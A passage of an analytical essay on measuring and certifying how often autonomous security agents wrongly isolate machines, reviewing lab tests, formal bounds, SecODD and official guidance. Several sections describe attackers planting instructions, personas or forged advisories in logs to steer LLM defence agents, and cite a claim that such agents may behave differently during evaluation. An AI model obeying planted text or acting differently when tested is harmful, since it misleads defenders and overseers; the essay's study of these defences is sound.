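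The totals have a similar problem. The 55 events and the other rule's 47 add up to 102, exactly twice the 51 rule blocks in the attribution count. Prinos and Brush do not explain the difference, so calculating a precise error rate from either total is risky.

The blocks on svchost.exe also do not show that anything stopped working. Microsoft says customers can ignore them, because the rule denies access to the memory of LSASS without stopping the program that requested it. These false blocks were therefore probably not false disruptions. The laboratory had no employees who might have noticed a disruption, so the study provides no rate of false disruption.

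Defender's log was not quite complete either. NodeZero recorded 15 actions that were prevented after the hostile program reached its target. Prinos and Brush found no matching block in Defender's records for two of them, or 13% (95% interval about 2% to 40%). A tester should therefore compare the product's log with an independent record where possible.

### Will the same test give the same answer next week?

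On 18 May 2026, Prinos and Brush ran a baseline attack with none of the agents' settings in place, and Defender's automation recorded 111 blocks. When they repeated the attack two days later on the same network with the same configuration, it recorded 991, 8.9 times as many. New types of block also appeared in the log.

Prinos and Brush attribute the change to Defender's automation, but the two attacks were not identical, because NodeZero does not always take the same route. Alerts accumulated from earlier runs also lead Defender to treat machines as high-risk and act more readily. In some early trials, Defender shut down so much of the attack that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush began fully clearing this history between runs only after the second pair, so the leftover alerts may account for much of the increase.

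However, clearing the history did not make the results stable. The table shows how many blocks Defender's automation made in the baseline attack and in the last attack of each trial.

| Pair | Baseline | Last attack, Sonnet 4.6 | Last attack, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3, after full clearing began | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4, after full clearing began | 71 | 34 | 924 |

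In the trial in the last row, Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to leave one protection switched off, which was already the default. The number of blocks still rose from 71 to 924. Anyone comparing the two attacks without knowing this might have concluded that the agent had caused the 13-fold increase.

Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the agent's blocks and the product's blocks side by side, and switching off individual components to see what each contributes. Their results also suggest repeating the baseline throughout a test instead of running it once at the start. The automation restricted the account where the attack began but did not restrict several others that NodeZero used, including administrators' accounts, so seeded tests that use only one administrator's account could give a misleading result.

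A company can handle drift better on a live network by comparing groups over the same period. Suppose it turns on its own agent for a random half of its 10,000 workstations and leaves Defender running on all of them. Over three months, experts find 13 false isolations in the half with the agent and four in the other. The agent therefore added an estimated nine, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 17 if the mistakes are independent. Any update from Microsoft reaches both halves, so it can't by itself explain the difference, but the agent's alerts might influence how Defender treats accounts that both halves share.

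That comparison measures what the agent adds, but the total can still change whenever Microsoft updates Defender. Any published rate should therefore be accompanied by its dates, the product's version and its automation settings. Repeating the same 20 seeded jobs every month would give warning of a change with little effort. If the agent ignored all of them in May but isolated machines during three of them in June, the May error rate would no longer be reliable, even if nobody at the company had changed a setting.

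## Can an attacker provoke false isolations, and can a test account for it?

Error rates from audit mode, seeded jobs and live use apply when nobody is trying to fool the agent. Suppose one administration job in 1,000 looks enough like an attack for the agent to isolate the machine. In ordinary work, that job may come up once a year. An intruder who discovers it can run it on every machine within reach in an afternoon, so the one-in-1,000 rate would not predict the damage.

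An attacker can also write some of the text in the logs that a defence agent reads. The log of a failed sign-in can include whatever username the visitor typed, and the log of a web request includes the requested address. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that read security logs, points out that an attacker who controls those fields controls part of the model's prompt.

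False isolations that an attacker provokes are also likely to do more damage than ordinary ones. An ordinary false isolation usually hits somebody's workstation, but an attacker will aim for the payment server or the administrators' accounts. By getting the agent to isolate these, the attacker can stop the business without ransomware.

### The SANS test

Enriquez (2026) named this technique in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student research paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The attacker produces signals strong enough to push an autonomous defence over its confidence threshold, so the defence disables the company's own access.

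Enriquez tried this on Microsoft Defender in a laboratory network that had 18 user accounts and combined a local directory with cloud services. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez simulated an intruder working by hand through several accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts in the directory once its confidence was high enough, including the local domain administrator's, which made the domain inaccessible.

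CSO Online links the result to Defender's new isolation feature, but the result concerns disabled accounts, so it does not show that an attacker can make Defender isolate healthy workstations. Some of the 18 actions may also have been correct, because any account the simulated intruder was using was compromised. To count false disruptions, testers need to list beforehand which accounts and devices the intruder will leave alone.

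The 18 errors out of 18 actions all had one cause, so they amount to one result and don't establish a 100% error rate. That result shows that the outcome is possible in a small domain under laboratory conditions. In a company with 10,000 employees, an intruder might have to raise suspicion about far more accounts to do the same.

Enriquez also saw automatic containment confuse analysts during a real incident in spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender had done this, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. They spent the emergency investigating what their own software had done. The initial containment was not an error, because Defender had detected a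 real theft.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It told CSO Online that customers should keep automatic disruption on, because a few extra minutes can make some attacks much more damaging, and should exclude particular users or devices where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, said that such features matter most to organisations with under-resourced security teams, but that attackers can use an unconfigured one to disable administrators' accounts and delay the response. However, short-staffed teams are also the least likely to have time to configure these features carefully.

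Only someone who can still sign in can reverse Defender's actions. According to Microsoft, when Defender disables an account that exists in both the local directory and the cloud directory, it disables both copies. If a company's administrators use only such accounts, Defender could mistakenly lock out the people who would reverse its actions.

### How far can an attacker raise the rate?

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem formally. Let P be the probability distribution of telemetry from healthy devices on ordinary days, and Q the distribution after an attacker has altered it. Let U be the set of disruptive actions, such as isolation. For an agent f, which turns telemetry X into an action, the false positive probability under attack is

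FP_Q(f) = Pr[f(X) is in U], where X comes from Q

The ordinary rate, FP_P(f), has the same formula with P in place of Q.

Their first result concerns a gate, an extra check that any disruptive action must pass. On the same telemetry, the gated agent makes only isolations that the original agent would also have made, so the gate cannot add false ones. If the gate blocks a disruption the agent would have made in a share ε of healthy cases, the false positive probability falls by ε.

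This guarantee also holds for altered telemetry, but it is weaker than it seems. An attacker who knows about the gate can look for telemetry that passes it, and ε may then be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the result a sanity guarantee, not a worst-case one. A gate that blocks everything would also satisfy it but would miss every attack.

The second result limits how much the attacker can gain. The total variation distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The agent disrupts a healthy device" is such an event, so

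FP_Q(f) ≤ FP_P(f) + d(P, Q)

If the ordinary rate is 0.1% and the distance is 0.05, the rate under attack can be at most 5.1%. On 10,000 workstations, false isolations could rise from 10 a day to as many as 510. The distance would be no more than 0.05 if, for example, the attacker altered the telemetry of only 500 of the 10,000 workstations. In the worst case, the agent would isolate all 500.

Together, the two results give the gated agent a bound of FP_P(f) + d(P, Q) − ε. To estimate ε from a test, Zhang and colleagues subtract a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) from the measured rate, where n is the number of altered cases and δ the accepted chance of error. Suppose the gate blocks 20 wrongful isolations in 1,000 altered cases. At 95% confidence the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is more than the measured 2%, so this method establishes no benefit. The exact binomial method gives an ε of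 at least about 1.3% and a bound of 3.8%. Both methods require the altered cases to be a random sample of what the attacker will do, which a tester can only guess.

In practice the bound is often too loose to use. Nobody knows the distance in advance, because the attacker chooses it, and measuring it across thousands of telemetry fields would take an enormous amount of data. The distance also doesn't reflect whether a change matters. If an attacker adds a meaningless character to every log entry, and ordinary entries never contain it, the distance is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out the agent isolating everything, even if the agent ignores that character. Zhang and colleagues' model limits the size of each change, the share of telemetry channels affected, the length of any delay and the share of historical data poisoned. None of these limits keeps the distance small, because an attacker could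 stay within the first and still alter every record slightly.

When the ordinary rate is low, even a small distance puts the bound far above it. If the ordinary rate is 0.001% per host-day, a distance of 0.001 allows a rate about 100 times higher. The bound is also the same for two agents with the same ordinary rate, even if one is much easier to fool, so it cannot help a company choose between them.

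Zhang and colleagues also built an agent in which one policy looks for threats, another opposes disruptive actions that lack evidence, and a person decides when the two disagree too much. On a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of benign cases, against 8.4–11.2% for three other detectors. The experiment they describe doesn't include the telemetry attacker, so 1.8% is the rate when nobody is trying to provoke false flags. The published figures also imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks, which largely explains the agent's 99.7% precision. If one case in 100,000 were an attack, the same agent's precision would be about 0.05%.

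### Planted text and the cost of filtering it

An attacker can also plant text that a language-model agent takes as guidance. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested four models on rating an alert's severity, summarising an incident, recommending a response and extracting indicators (the addresses, domains and file fingerprints that identify an attack). They planted misleading text in alerts, logs, support tickets, retrieved documents and the model's stored notes.

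The attacks affected severity ratings most. Each model rated 64 attacked cases and got 27–56% of them wrong. The planted text did not cause all of these errors. Claude Opus 4.5 got 53% of the attacked cases wrong, but only 22% of the cases were ones it got wrong with the planted text and right without it. A tester who doesn't also run the cases without the planted text will attribute some of the model's ordinary errors to the attack.

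StateFence, the defence that Dai and Guerra-Manzanares propose, protects each task differently. To rate severity, it combines filtered evidence with hand-written rules that override the model's rating when the evidence matches certain patterns. This reduced the share of cases in which planted text turned a right rating into a wrong one from 19–25% to 2–6%. The rules fit the kinds of incident in the test, so a company with different incidents may gain less. On a separate set of public security data, 5% of cases went from right to wrong with StateFence, compared with 12–17% for three general-purpose filters.

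Broad filtering, which deletes anything that looks like an instruction, often made results worse. Without the severity rules, it made ratings worse for all four models, and Opus 4.5's share of correct ratings fell from 47% to 27%. In indicator extraction, a broad filter cut the average success rate from 88% with no defence to 46%, because it deleted the suspicious strings that the models were supposed to report. A version of StateFence that kept those strings reached 95%.

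Filtering could also cause false isolations directly. The filter deletes lines with phrases such as "do not escalate", which an attacker might plant. But an administrator might write the same words in the change record for a planned migration, and deleting that line would remove the best evidence that the machine is healthy.

StateFence does not provide a false isolation rate. Its models recommended actions without carrying them out, and most of the planted text was meant to make them underreact. The results show that an attacker can influence a model's decisions through the evidence, but attempts to provoke isolations might succeed at a different rate.

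Studies also differ on which planted text works best. Direct commands did the most damage to severity ratings in StateFence's tests, but had no effect in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which tested the older GPT-4o mini on 200 logs per condition. The strongest attack on classification in that paper was getting the model to adopt a different persona. Forged advisories and log entries worked best in Barnes's OpenSec. A tester who tries only one kind of text could easily conclude that a vulnerable agent is safe.

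### Three ways to limit the damage

Enriquez calls for "privilege-aware safeguards" and "system-level constraints". One such constraint is a cap on how many devices or accounts the agent may restrict in a given time. A cap of ten isolations an hour limits a provoked outage to 120 workstations in a 12-hour night, or £600,000 at £5,000 each, whatever evidence the attacker invents. This limit requires no statistical assumption, but it holds only if the cap runs in separate software that the agent cannot change.

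The cap slows the company's response to real attacks. If a worm infects 50 machines at once, the agent needs about five hours to isolate them all. An attacker can also use up the cap with decoys and then start the real intrusion, so it makes sense to call an analyst as soon as the agent reaches the limit. A simple cap also counts all accounts equally, so with a limit of five accounts, the agent in Enriquez's laboratory could still have disabled the domain administrator first.

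Protected accounts address that weakness. Defender lets customers exclude users, devices and internet addresses from automatic containment, and Palo Alto Networks' *Manage automation exclusion policies* describes a similar list for critical users, addresses and domains. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. Intruders want administrators' accounts most, and one who steals an excluded administrator's account can keep using it until a person intervenes.

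A reasonable compromise is to exclude one or two emergency accounts that nobody uses for daily work, and to raise an alarm whenever someone signs in to one. The company should then test the exclusion. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* notes that exclusions do not cover responses triggered by custom detections, so a customer's own rule could still disable an excluded account. For critical machines, a narrower action may be better than none. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) introduced a form of containment at Microsoft that is meant to block the attacker while keeping assets such as domain controllers running.

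The remaining option is to require independent evidence before a disruptive action. StateFence lets a model recommend containing a machine or blocking an address only if it cites at least two sources. The software counts the sources but does not check that they support the action, so an attacker who can write to both a log and a ticket can satisfy the rule. An intruder who controls a device might also be able to trigger two detectors that both read its telemetry, as at QNET. A record from a network switch or a sign-in server would be harder to forge from that device.

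Requiring two sources to agree makes the agent miss more attacks. If each source detects 90% of intrusions and their misses are independent, only 81% of intrusions are detected by both, so the missed-attack rate rises from 10% to 19%. The agent also has to wait for the slower source.

I expect most companies to need a cap and a protected emergency account, whatever else they choose, because both still work after the attacker has fooled the agent.

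### Reporting an adversarial result

An adversarial test cannot produce a rate in the ordinary sense. If testers make 25 attempts to provoke a false isolation and three succeed, a real attacker who finds one of those three methods will repeat it, so 3 in 25 does not predict how often real attacks will succeed. A test with no successes does not give an upper confidence bound either, because future attackers will not choose their methods at random from the ones the testers tried.

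It is better to report the result as the worst case testers found with a stated amount of effort. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, for example, state that they wrote 12 attacks by hand, knowing how the defence worked, but did not refine them by trying them on the model. With StateFence, the model handled all 12 correctly. Because the paper describes the effort, readers can see that it was modest and that an attacker with a week to experiment might do better.

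A hypothetical report on the company with 10,000 workstations could set the two kinds of evidence side by side.

| | Ordinary operation | Provoked by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 3.65 million host-days | Two testers for ten working days |
| Starting access | Not applicable | One ordinary employee's account |
| Knowledge of the agent | Not applicable | Public documentation, and a view of its responses |
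| False isolations | 4 in the year | 40 in the worst of 25 attempts |
| Longest outage | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Administrators locked out | No | No |

The first column supports a forecast of at most about nine false isolations a year, if the mistakes are independent and conditions stay the same. The 40 in the second column is a minimum for what a determined attacker could cause, since more time or better access might reveal something worse. Adding or averaging the columns would produce a number that describes neither situation.

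After an update, the testers should repeat the attempts that worked before and look for new ones. If the agent resists all the old methods, the developers may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those particular examples.

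## Can a measured rate certify an agent to act without human review?

A company that has measured its agent's ordinary error rate, and has let testers try to provoke something worse, still has to decide whether the agent may act alone. It needs evidence that passing a test with a 1% limit means the agent will make few mistakes on the company's own network, and separate evidence that making few mistakes there means the agent is safe to switch on.

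### From a passed test to a decision

Suppose a vendor finds 8 false isolations among 2,000 isolations across all its customers. The 95% upper bound is about 0.7%, so the agent met a 1% limit in that test. To rely on even this limited claim, a buyer has to know what the vendor counted as false, who judged the isolations, how the vendor selected them and whether it set the sample size in advance.

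Whether the agent will stay below 1% on a particular network depends on how closely that network resembles those of the vendor's other customers. Most of those customers may have ordinary office machines, while the buyer runs its own deployment scripts on half of its workstations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns that vendor claims, demonstrations and limited testing are not enough. It advises companies to test tools in their own environments, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

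A local trial can refute the vendor's figure much sooner than it can confirm it. At nine isolations a year, a company would wait decades for confirmation. But if two of its first six isolations were false and the two errors had unrelated causes, it could reasonably conclude that the vendor's 1% figure does not apply to it. If 1% of an agent's isolations were false in the long run, it would make two or more errors in six isolations only about 0.15% of the time.

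No test can show that the remaining harm is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm an outage does, who suffers it and what the organisation gains in return. Given the same rate, an insurer whose claims staff lose an hour's work and a hospital whose nurses lose access to drug records could reasonably reach opposite decisions. Somebody with authority over the affected service has to make that decision, and the security team often lacks that authority.

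### What independent product tests certify

Independent laboratories already certify security products, and false positives count towards the result. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, has required zero false alarms on common business software for its business certification. SE Labs in Britain scores products on how they handle legitimate applications. MITRE, an American non-profit, added harmless activity to its 2024 evaluation to see which products would flag it.

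These results count alarms or blocks on programs, files and actions, not false isolations. If a laboratory tried 300 harmless programs and a product flagged none, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 1% of such programs. A customer could not convert that into false isolations per host-day, because harmless work is most likely to trigger isolation when an administrator uses familiar tools in unusual ways, not when someone installs a popular program.

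Tests made up only of attacks cannot measure how often an agent isolates healthy machines by mistake. AV-Comparatives' test of endpoint prevention and response, for example, has used 50 attack scenarios. If a product isolated the attacked machine in all 50, the result would only put an upper bound of about 6% on the rate at which it misses attacks.

### SecODD: certifying the limits of the agent's authority

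A certificate can also restrict what the agent may do. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may drive itself. Their version is a declared set of combinations:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A is the set of asset types, T the times, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the permitted actions. An action is in scope only if the combination of all four is on the list, so an agent might be allowed to isolate a test machine during a quiet period but not during a software rollout. Kang and colleagues give an example for a company's security team.

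| Dimension | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production devices, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one device | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several customers |

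The list has an exception that may temporarily let the agent isolate a production machine if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent attestation (a check that systems are in their expected state). This is sensible in a real attack, but it makes the agent's authority depend on the same judgement the agent gets wrong when it isolates a legitimate system. Harmless activity that looks like ransomware would meet one of the two requirements.

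Kang and colleagues then define four control states, three of which correspond to a tier of obligations.

| Control state | What happens | Tier and main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The agent proposes and a person decides | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance |
| Reversible automated | The agent takes actions that operators can undo within a set time, such as quarantining one device | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and update controls |
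| High-impact automated | The agent takes pre-authorised actions, such as freezing a service account on a critical system, and people must review them afterwards | Tier 3: all seven safe-harbour conditions, formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reporting to a registry |
| Halt | Operators suspend the agent and cut its authority to a minimum | None |

In the high-impact tier, two people must approve any action that affects identities, customer-facing systems or policy across customers.

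#### The probability of a timely override

Many companies describe human oversight by saying that an analyst watches a dashboard. Kang and colleagues replace this with a quantity that an auditor can estimate:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[a qualified person overrides within the deadline, given control state s at time t]

Evidence that staff can override the agent in time comes from logs of how quickly they acknowledge alerts, tests of the override channel and records of who was on call. Suppose a qualified analyst responds within ten minutes 95% of the time by day and 60% at night, and the override channel works 99% of the time. If the two are independent, the probability that an analyst responds in time and the override works is about 94% by day and 59% at night. A company could reasonably certify the same agent for office hours only. According to Turner, the NCSC's interim advice similarly suggests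 running early experiments when more people are around, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

Even when the probability is high, people may not prevent false isolations, because isolation can finish within seconds, as at QNET. An analyst who meets a ten-minute deadline then only shortens the outage. An analyst who promptly reconnects an infected machine also gets full credit under this measure.

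#### The seven safe-harbour conditions

A safe harbour, in law, is a set of conditions that protects those who meet them. Kang and colleagues are careful to say that theirs grants no legal immunity. It is a way of showing that a company took due care, and all seven conditions must hold:

1. The company declares a numbered version of the operational design domain and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within the override deadline.
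3. An independent evaluation supplies evidence from simulated attacks and audit mode, within the declared domain.
4. A tamper-evident log records the agent's inputs, versions, confidence scores, commands and overrides.
5. The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Operators have several channels for overriding the agent, and rehearse both override and rollback on a published schedule.
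7. The company reports incidents to the responsible registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

None of the seven sets a maximum rate of false isolation or a number of isolations to observe. An agent that isolated a healthy workstation every day could meet them all, as long as it stayed in scope and people released the machines on time.

The same gap appears in the formula that Kang and colleagues propose for reviewing an incident:

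L = α × (1 if the action was out of scope) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if a safe-harbour condition failed)

The score L measures how much accountability falls on the company that deployed the agent, and policymakers choose the three weights in its formula. With every weight set to 1 and a 95% chance of timely override, an out-of-scope isolation scores 1.05, and an in-scope isolation scores 0.05 whether the device was infected or healthy. The formula can help decide who should answer for an outage, but a low score is not evidence that outages are rare.

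#### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply this to an agent that sees a burst of file renaming on a critical application server. The agent mistakes the renaming, which is part of an approved migration, for ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes a service account, which software uses to sign in. The isolation interrupts a service that customers are using.

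The audit finds that the action was out of scope because the agent had no information about the migration. The other three checks pass because at least 95% of the required records exist, at least 95% of overrides meet the deadline, and staff have rehearsed the rollback. The company is responsible for failing to connect its change calendar to the agent, and the supplier for not testing how the agent handles such changes. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to giving advice whenever change information is missing, and would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. They would also suspend its authority after repeated false positives on the same type of critical asset.

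Those remedies are good, and the first is easy to test with seeded jobs. The classification is more doubtful. Kang and colleagues put this agent in the reversible tier, although freezing a service account on a critical system is their own example of a high-impact action. In the higher tier, the action would have needed approval from two people. The scenario mentions no such approval, so the check on human oversight would probably fail. A company could likewise reduce its obligations by describing a drastic action as reversible.

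The evaluation consists of this scenario and another in which clock drift causes a burst of failed sign-ins and an agent revokes credentials across an organisation. The assumptions in each scenario determine what passes and what fails. Kang and colleagues did not measure a deployed system, and they say their thresholds still need calibrating with audit-mode records and override drills from real security teams. SecODD is a useful list of what should accompany an error rate, but there is no evidence yet that companies using it have fewer outages.

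### Workstations, servers and industrial equipment

The case for certifying an agent to act without human review is strongest for isolating workstations. Martin reports that Chismon's September post for the NCSC proposes judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one workstation usually affects one person, the effects are predictable, and an operator can normally reverse it. Isolating a payment server is worse on almost every criterion. Reconnecting it takes no longer than reconnecting a workstation, but the payments that failed in the meantime may need repairing one by one.

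An agent needs a lower error rate to isolate servers than to isolate workstations, but there are fewer server isolations from which to measure it. Suppose an agent makes nine correct isolations a year and 1% of all its isolations are false, which adds about 0.09 false isolations a year. These would cost about £450 a year on workstations, at £5,000 each, and about £180,000 a year on payment servers, at £2 million each. To bring the server figure down to £450, the false share would have to be about 0.0025%. Showing that would take roughly 120,000 server isolations without a mistake, or 600 years of data for a vendor that saw 200 a year.

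That comparison is a little harsh, because an attacker on a payment server can also do more damage, so a company may accept more harm from mistaken isolation there. The company might also pool different kinds of server to collect evidence faster. But a good record on a mail server is weak evidence about a payroll server, because the two run different software at different hours.

Certifying an agent is even harder for industrial equipment, because a pump controller may keep running after an agent isolates it, while the operators lose the ability to see or correct what it is doing. Reconnecting the controller does not undo whatever happened to the water in the meantime. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes the person at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what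 they can disconnect without interrupting supply. If the utility does not know what it can safely disconnect, an agent has no reliable list to follow, and a pooled false isolation rate from office laptops is irrelevant.

The utility could still certify an agent for its office laptops, but it would first have to check that none of them also controls the plant. That depends on how the network is wired, not on the agent's accuracy.

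### What the authorities ask for

Official advice mostly supports the same division, though it is stricter in places. The broadest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and must not leave that to the agent.

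The guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it does not clearly cover a product such as Defender, which combines rules with other kinds of machine learning. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages rather than banning autonomy, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw its authority.

The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guide to AI in cyber defence comes closest to a rule for isolation, but two of its recommendations conflict. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", which would include every isolation of a workstation, since isolation changes the machine's state. It also recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a workstation is narrow and reversible, so the agent could do it alone if the company had approved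 the action beforehand. Allowing this fits better with the rest of the guide, which also suggests that AI could run several response plans at machine speed while people keep control of high-impact decisions.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May, Britain's NCSC favoured using agents for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. Under the interim advice from August, named people should be responsible for an agent's activity, and there should be a way to halt it immediately. Turner notes that halting an agent may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping the program. Formal guidance will replace this advice.

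The NCSC's Chismon goes further and, by Martin's account, argues in the September post that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because mistakes do so much harm and success is so hard to measure. An attacker can tell whether malware has contacted its server, but a defender often gets no clear signal that an action worked. Chismon suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat intelligence, and calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem. The NCSC plans a research agenda on this problem as part of Cyber Shield, and its long-term plan depends on solving it.

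American advice has concentrated on speed. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to attack government bodies and critical infrastructure. It tells organisations to "designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions", so that people can act without waiting for a meeting. The alert does not mention autonomous defence agents, so a vendor who cites it as official support for unattended isolation is overstating what it says.

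All of this is advice, whereas the EU's AI Act is law, though it may not apply to these agents. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in critical infrastructure such as water, electricity and digital networks. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much. However, the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide its interpretation) say that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent that only isolates infected computers is therefore probably exempt from the oversight rules. One that also adjusts pumps or power supplies probably is not, because cybersecurity is no longer its only purpose. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up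 to 16 months.

The joint guidance, the Australian guide and the CISA alert do not specify an acceptable rate of false isolation, so a company that wants one has to set its own.

### Should a person approve each isolation?

One argument against requiring human approval is that an attack continues while the request waits. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid Security, told Zurier that attackers working at machine speed will beat defenders who govern access at human speed. He asked the government to fund automated defences and set practical standards for automated containment. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens pointed out that a rural hospital or a water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. If containment needed approval at 3 a.m., the attacker would be left alone until morning.

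Both executives work for security companies, but their point about unstaffed nights holds regardless. It is less certain how much faster attacks have become. In September, Martin wrote that no rise in attacks had yet matched the record rate of software patches. By the end of November, CISA was describing numerous incidents, but it did not say how many there were or how many faster containment would have stopped.

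Reviewers also make mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" as risks, and suggests asking vendors how they prevent analysts from trusting the software blindly. Fatigue can make analysts too quick to refuse requests or too quick to approve them. An analyst who receives 374 isolation requests a year, of which nine are justified, will learn to refuse them. If the agent has 99% precision, analysts at the same company will get used to approving everything, because they will see only one unjustified request in about 11 years.

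Rough arithmetic shows when human approval is worthwhile for the agent that makes 365 false isolations and nine correct ones a year. If its reviewers were as accurate as the hurried analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study, who judged 5 of 46 harmless cases malicious and dismissed 4 of 23 malicious ones, they would prevent about 325 false isolations, saving £1.6 million at £5,000 each. They would also refuse about 1.6 correct isolations, costing nearly £800,000 if each would have prevented a £500,000 loss. The other 7.4 correct isolations would be delayed. Approval would therefore save money only if the delay added less than about £114,000 to the damage from each of those intrusions.

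For a 99% precise agent on workstations, the same reviewers would save about £400 a year and still refuse 1.6 correct isolations, so approval would do far more harm than good. If the noisy agent could also isolate the payment server, and did so wrongly once a year, approval would be worthwhile as long as the delay cost less than about £350,000 per intrusion. Deciding whether to require human approval therefore takes the measured rate, the costs and the reviewers' own error rates. The rates used here come from one small study, so a company should measure its own, for example by slipping known false requests into the queue.

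The best argument for keeping people involved is that no test covers conditions nobody has thought of. A person who sees 50 isolation requests arrive at once can phone the IT department and ask what is going on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments. They conclude that these gaps make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". They add that agents built on language models may behave differently during evaluation, which would undermine even a large test.

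This argument is strong against a certificate that lets an agent do anything it judges necessary, but weaker against one that limits the agent to isolating ten workstations an hour, because that limit holds even in conditions nobody foresaw. People are not reliable in new situations either. The analysts Enriquez observed mistook containment by their own software for the work of an intruder.

Chismon's demand that somebody answer for each action is harder to dismiss, but answering for an action does not always require approving it individually. According to Eichenbaum, the FBI's Countershift programme tells organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to act. A manager who approves a narrow set of isolations beforehand, knowing the likely number of mistakes, can answer for each isolation. Nobody can do that for an agent whose possible actions are too varied to list, which is a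 good reason to keep individual approval for most patches and configuration changes.

### What a defensible certificate would state

A certificate for the company with 10,000 workstations might look like this. The figures are hypothetical.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agent | Product version, model, prompt and automation settings |
| Permitted action | Isolation of employee workstations that support no shared service |
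| Excluded | Servers, industrial equipment, emergency accounts, and any machine in an approved change |
| Pooled evidence | 8 false isolations in 2,000; upper bound 0.7%; experts judged every case |
| Local evidence | No false isolations in 300,000 host-days of audit mode; upper bound about 37 a year |
| Missed attacks | 3 of 12 authorised test intrusions missed after 30 minutes |
| Provoked errors | Worst case found, with the testers' time and access |
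| Hard limit | Ten isolations an hour, enforced by separate software |
| Release | An analyst can reconnect a machine within ten minutes in 94% of cases by day and 59% at night |
| Accepted harm | Up to £185,000 a year in ordinary false isolations, signed by the head of operations |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier under the conditions below |

The certificate should not combine the pooled and local figures, because they support different claims. The £185,000 covers only ordinary mistakes, at £5,000 each, and the hourly limit is meant to address other kinds of mistake.

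The hardest part is deciding when the certificate lapses. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a new type of action should suspend it immediately, until the company has replayed stored telemetry through the new version and tried that version on a small group of machines. A major network change, such as a new administration tool, should likewise suspend it for the affected machines.

Applying that rule to every update would be unworkable, because security products may receive new detection data several times a day. It would also conflict with SecODD's requirement to install safety-critical updates promptly. Yet the file that caused the CrowdStrike outage was a routine content update. A reasonable compromise is to keep the certificate valid after such updates only if the vendor releases them in stages and the hourly limit runs in software that the updates cannot change. The certificate should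 state that each update weakens the measured rate as evidence.

Too many false isolations should also suspend the agent's authority to act without review. The highest rate consistent with the local evidence is about three a month. At that rate, eight or more would occur in only about 1% of months if the mistakes were independent. Eight in a month is therefore a sensible point at which to stop the agent and investigate, even if one script caused them all. Kang and colleagues would also suspend an agent's authority after a failed rollback rehearsal, until staff have repeated the rehearsal successfully.

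The certificate also has to specify what the agent does once the certification lapses. When an analyst is on duty, the obvious choice is for the agent to only recommend actions. A company with no overnight staff would then lose its only defence during those hours, so it should decide beforehand whether to pay for someone on call, leave the agent running under a lower hourly limit, or accept an unprotected night.
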